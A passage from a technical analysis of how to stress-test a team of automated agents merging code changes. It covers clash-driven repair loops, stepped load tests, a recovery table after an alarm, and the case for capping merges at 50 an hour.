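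**Conditions.** The testers build a closed copy of the company's systems, with no internet access, an automatic stop and realistic delays. They set the worst conditions the company permits, such as the slowest automatic tests and the most crowded part of the code. If they used an easy part of the code, with a 1 per cent chance of a clash and a delay of 20 minutes, the team would not reach its maximum of 80 merges an hour until it took on almost 59 tasks an hour, and the testers would set the upper limit there rather than at 25.

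They start at 10 tasks an hour and raise the rate by two at a time. A 10 per cent margin above the intended limit would take them to 22, where the team merges about 33 changes an hour and seems fine, so they keep raising the rate. Each step has to be long because, if repairs follow half an hour after each clash, a team at 26 tasks an hour takes about 11 hours to climb from 40 merges an hour to 80. After a two-hour step, the team would be at 46 merges an hour and would look stable.

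The testers can shorten the search by adding a few extra changes at each step and measuring how much of the excess remains half an hour later. The share remaining is 40 per cent at 16 tasks an hour, 60 at 21, 80 at 24 and 100 at 25. Real measurements would be much noisier, so each would need several repeats.

At every step they also disturb the team by holding back finished changes and releasing them together, so that it merges at its maximum rate for half an hour. The team recovers at 14 tasks an hour but not at 18.

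Once the team is stuck making repairs, the testers lower the rate of new tasks by one an hour at each step until the repairs die away, which happens at 15 an hour. True uses the same method for a simulated bogie. To check that tempo is the cause, the testers replay the same tasks at half the pace.

**Alarm.** Repairs make up about 28 per cent of changes at 20 tasks an hour. They make up 72 per cent at the tipping point, so an alarm at 40 per cent would come in time for all but the most sudden surges. If the team is already merging 80 changes an hour, its recovery depends on how far the operator cuts the flow of new tasks:

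| New tasks per hour after the alarm | Time until the team merges fewer than 20 changes an hour |
|---|---|
| 18 | Never |
| 15 | 6 hours |
| 12 | 3.5 hours |
| 0 | 1.5 hours |

These times assume that no backlog has built up. Software should make the cut, because a person might try 18 first and lose hours.

The team fails its test at the intended 20 tasks an hour. The company could lower the limit to 15, but it would do better to cap merges at 50 an hour. Fifty merges create 25 repairs, which leaves room for 25 new tasks, so a team taking on 20 would recover from any surge. The cap would not slow ordinary work, which needs about 28 merges an hour. Agents would have to wait for a free place before copying the code, because copies made earlier would age during the wait and clash more.

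The cap also helps as the codebase ages. If the chance of a clash rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent, 80 merges create 80 repairs, and an uncapped team stays stuck even with no new tasks. A capped team can still recover at up to 18 tasks an hour, but no longer at 20. The company should record the rate of clashes in service and repeat the test if that rate rises above 2 per cent.
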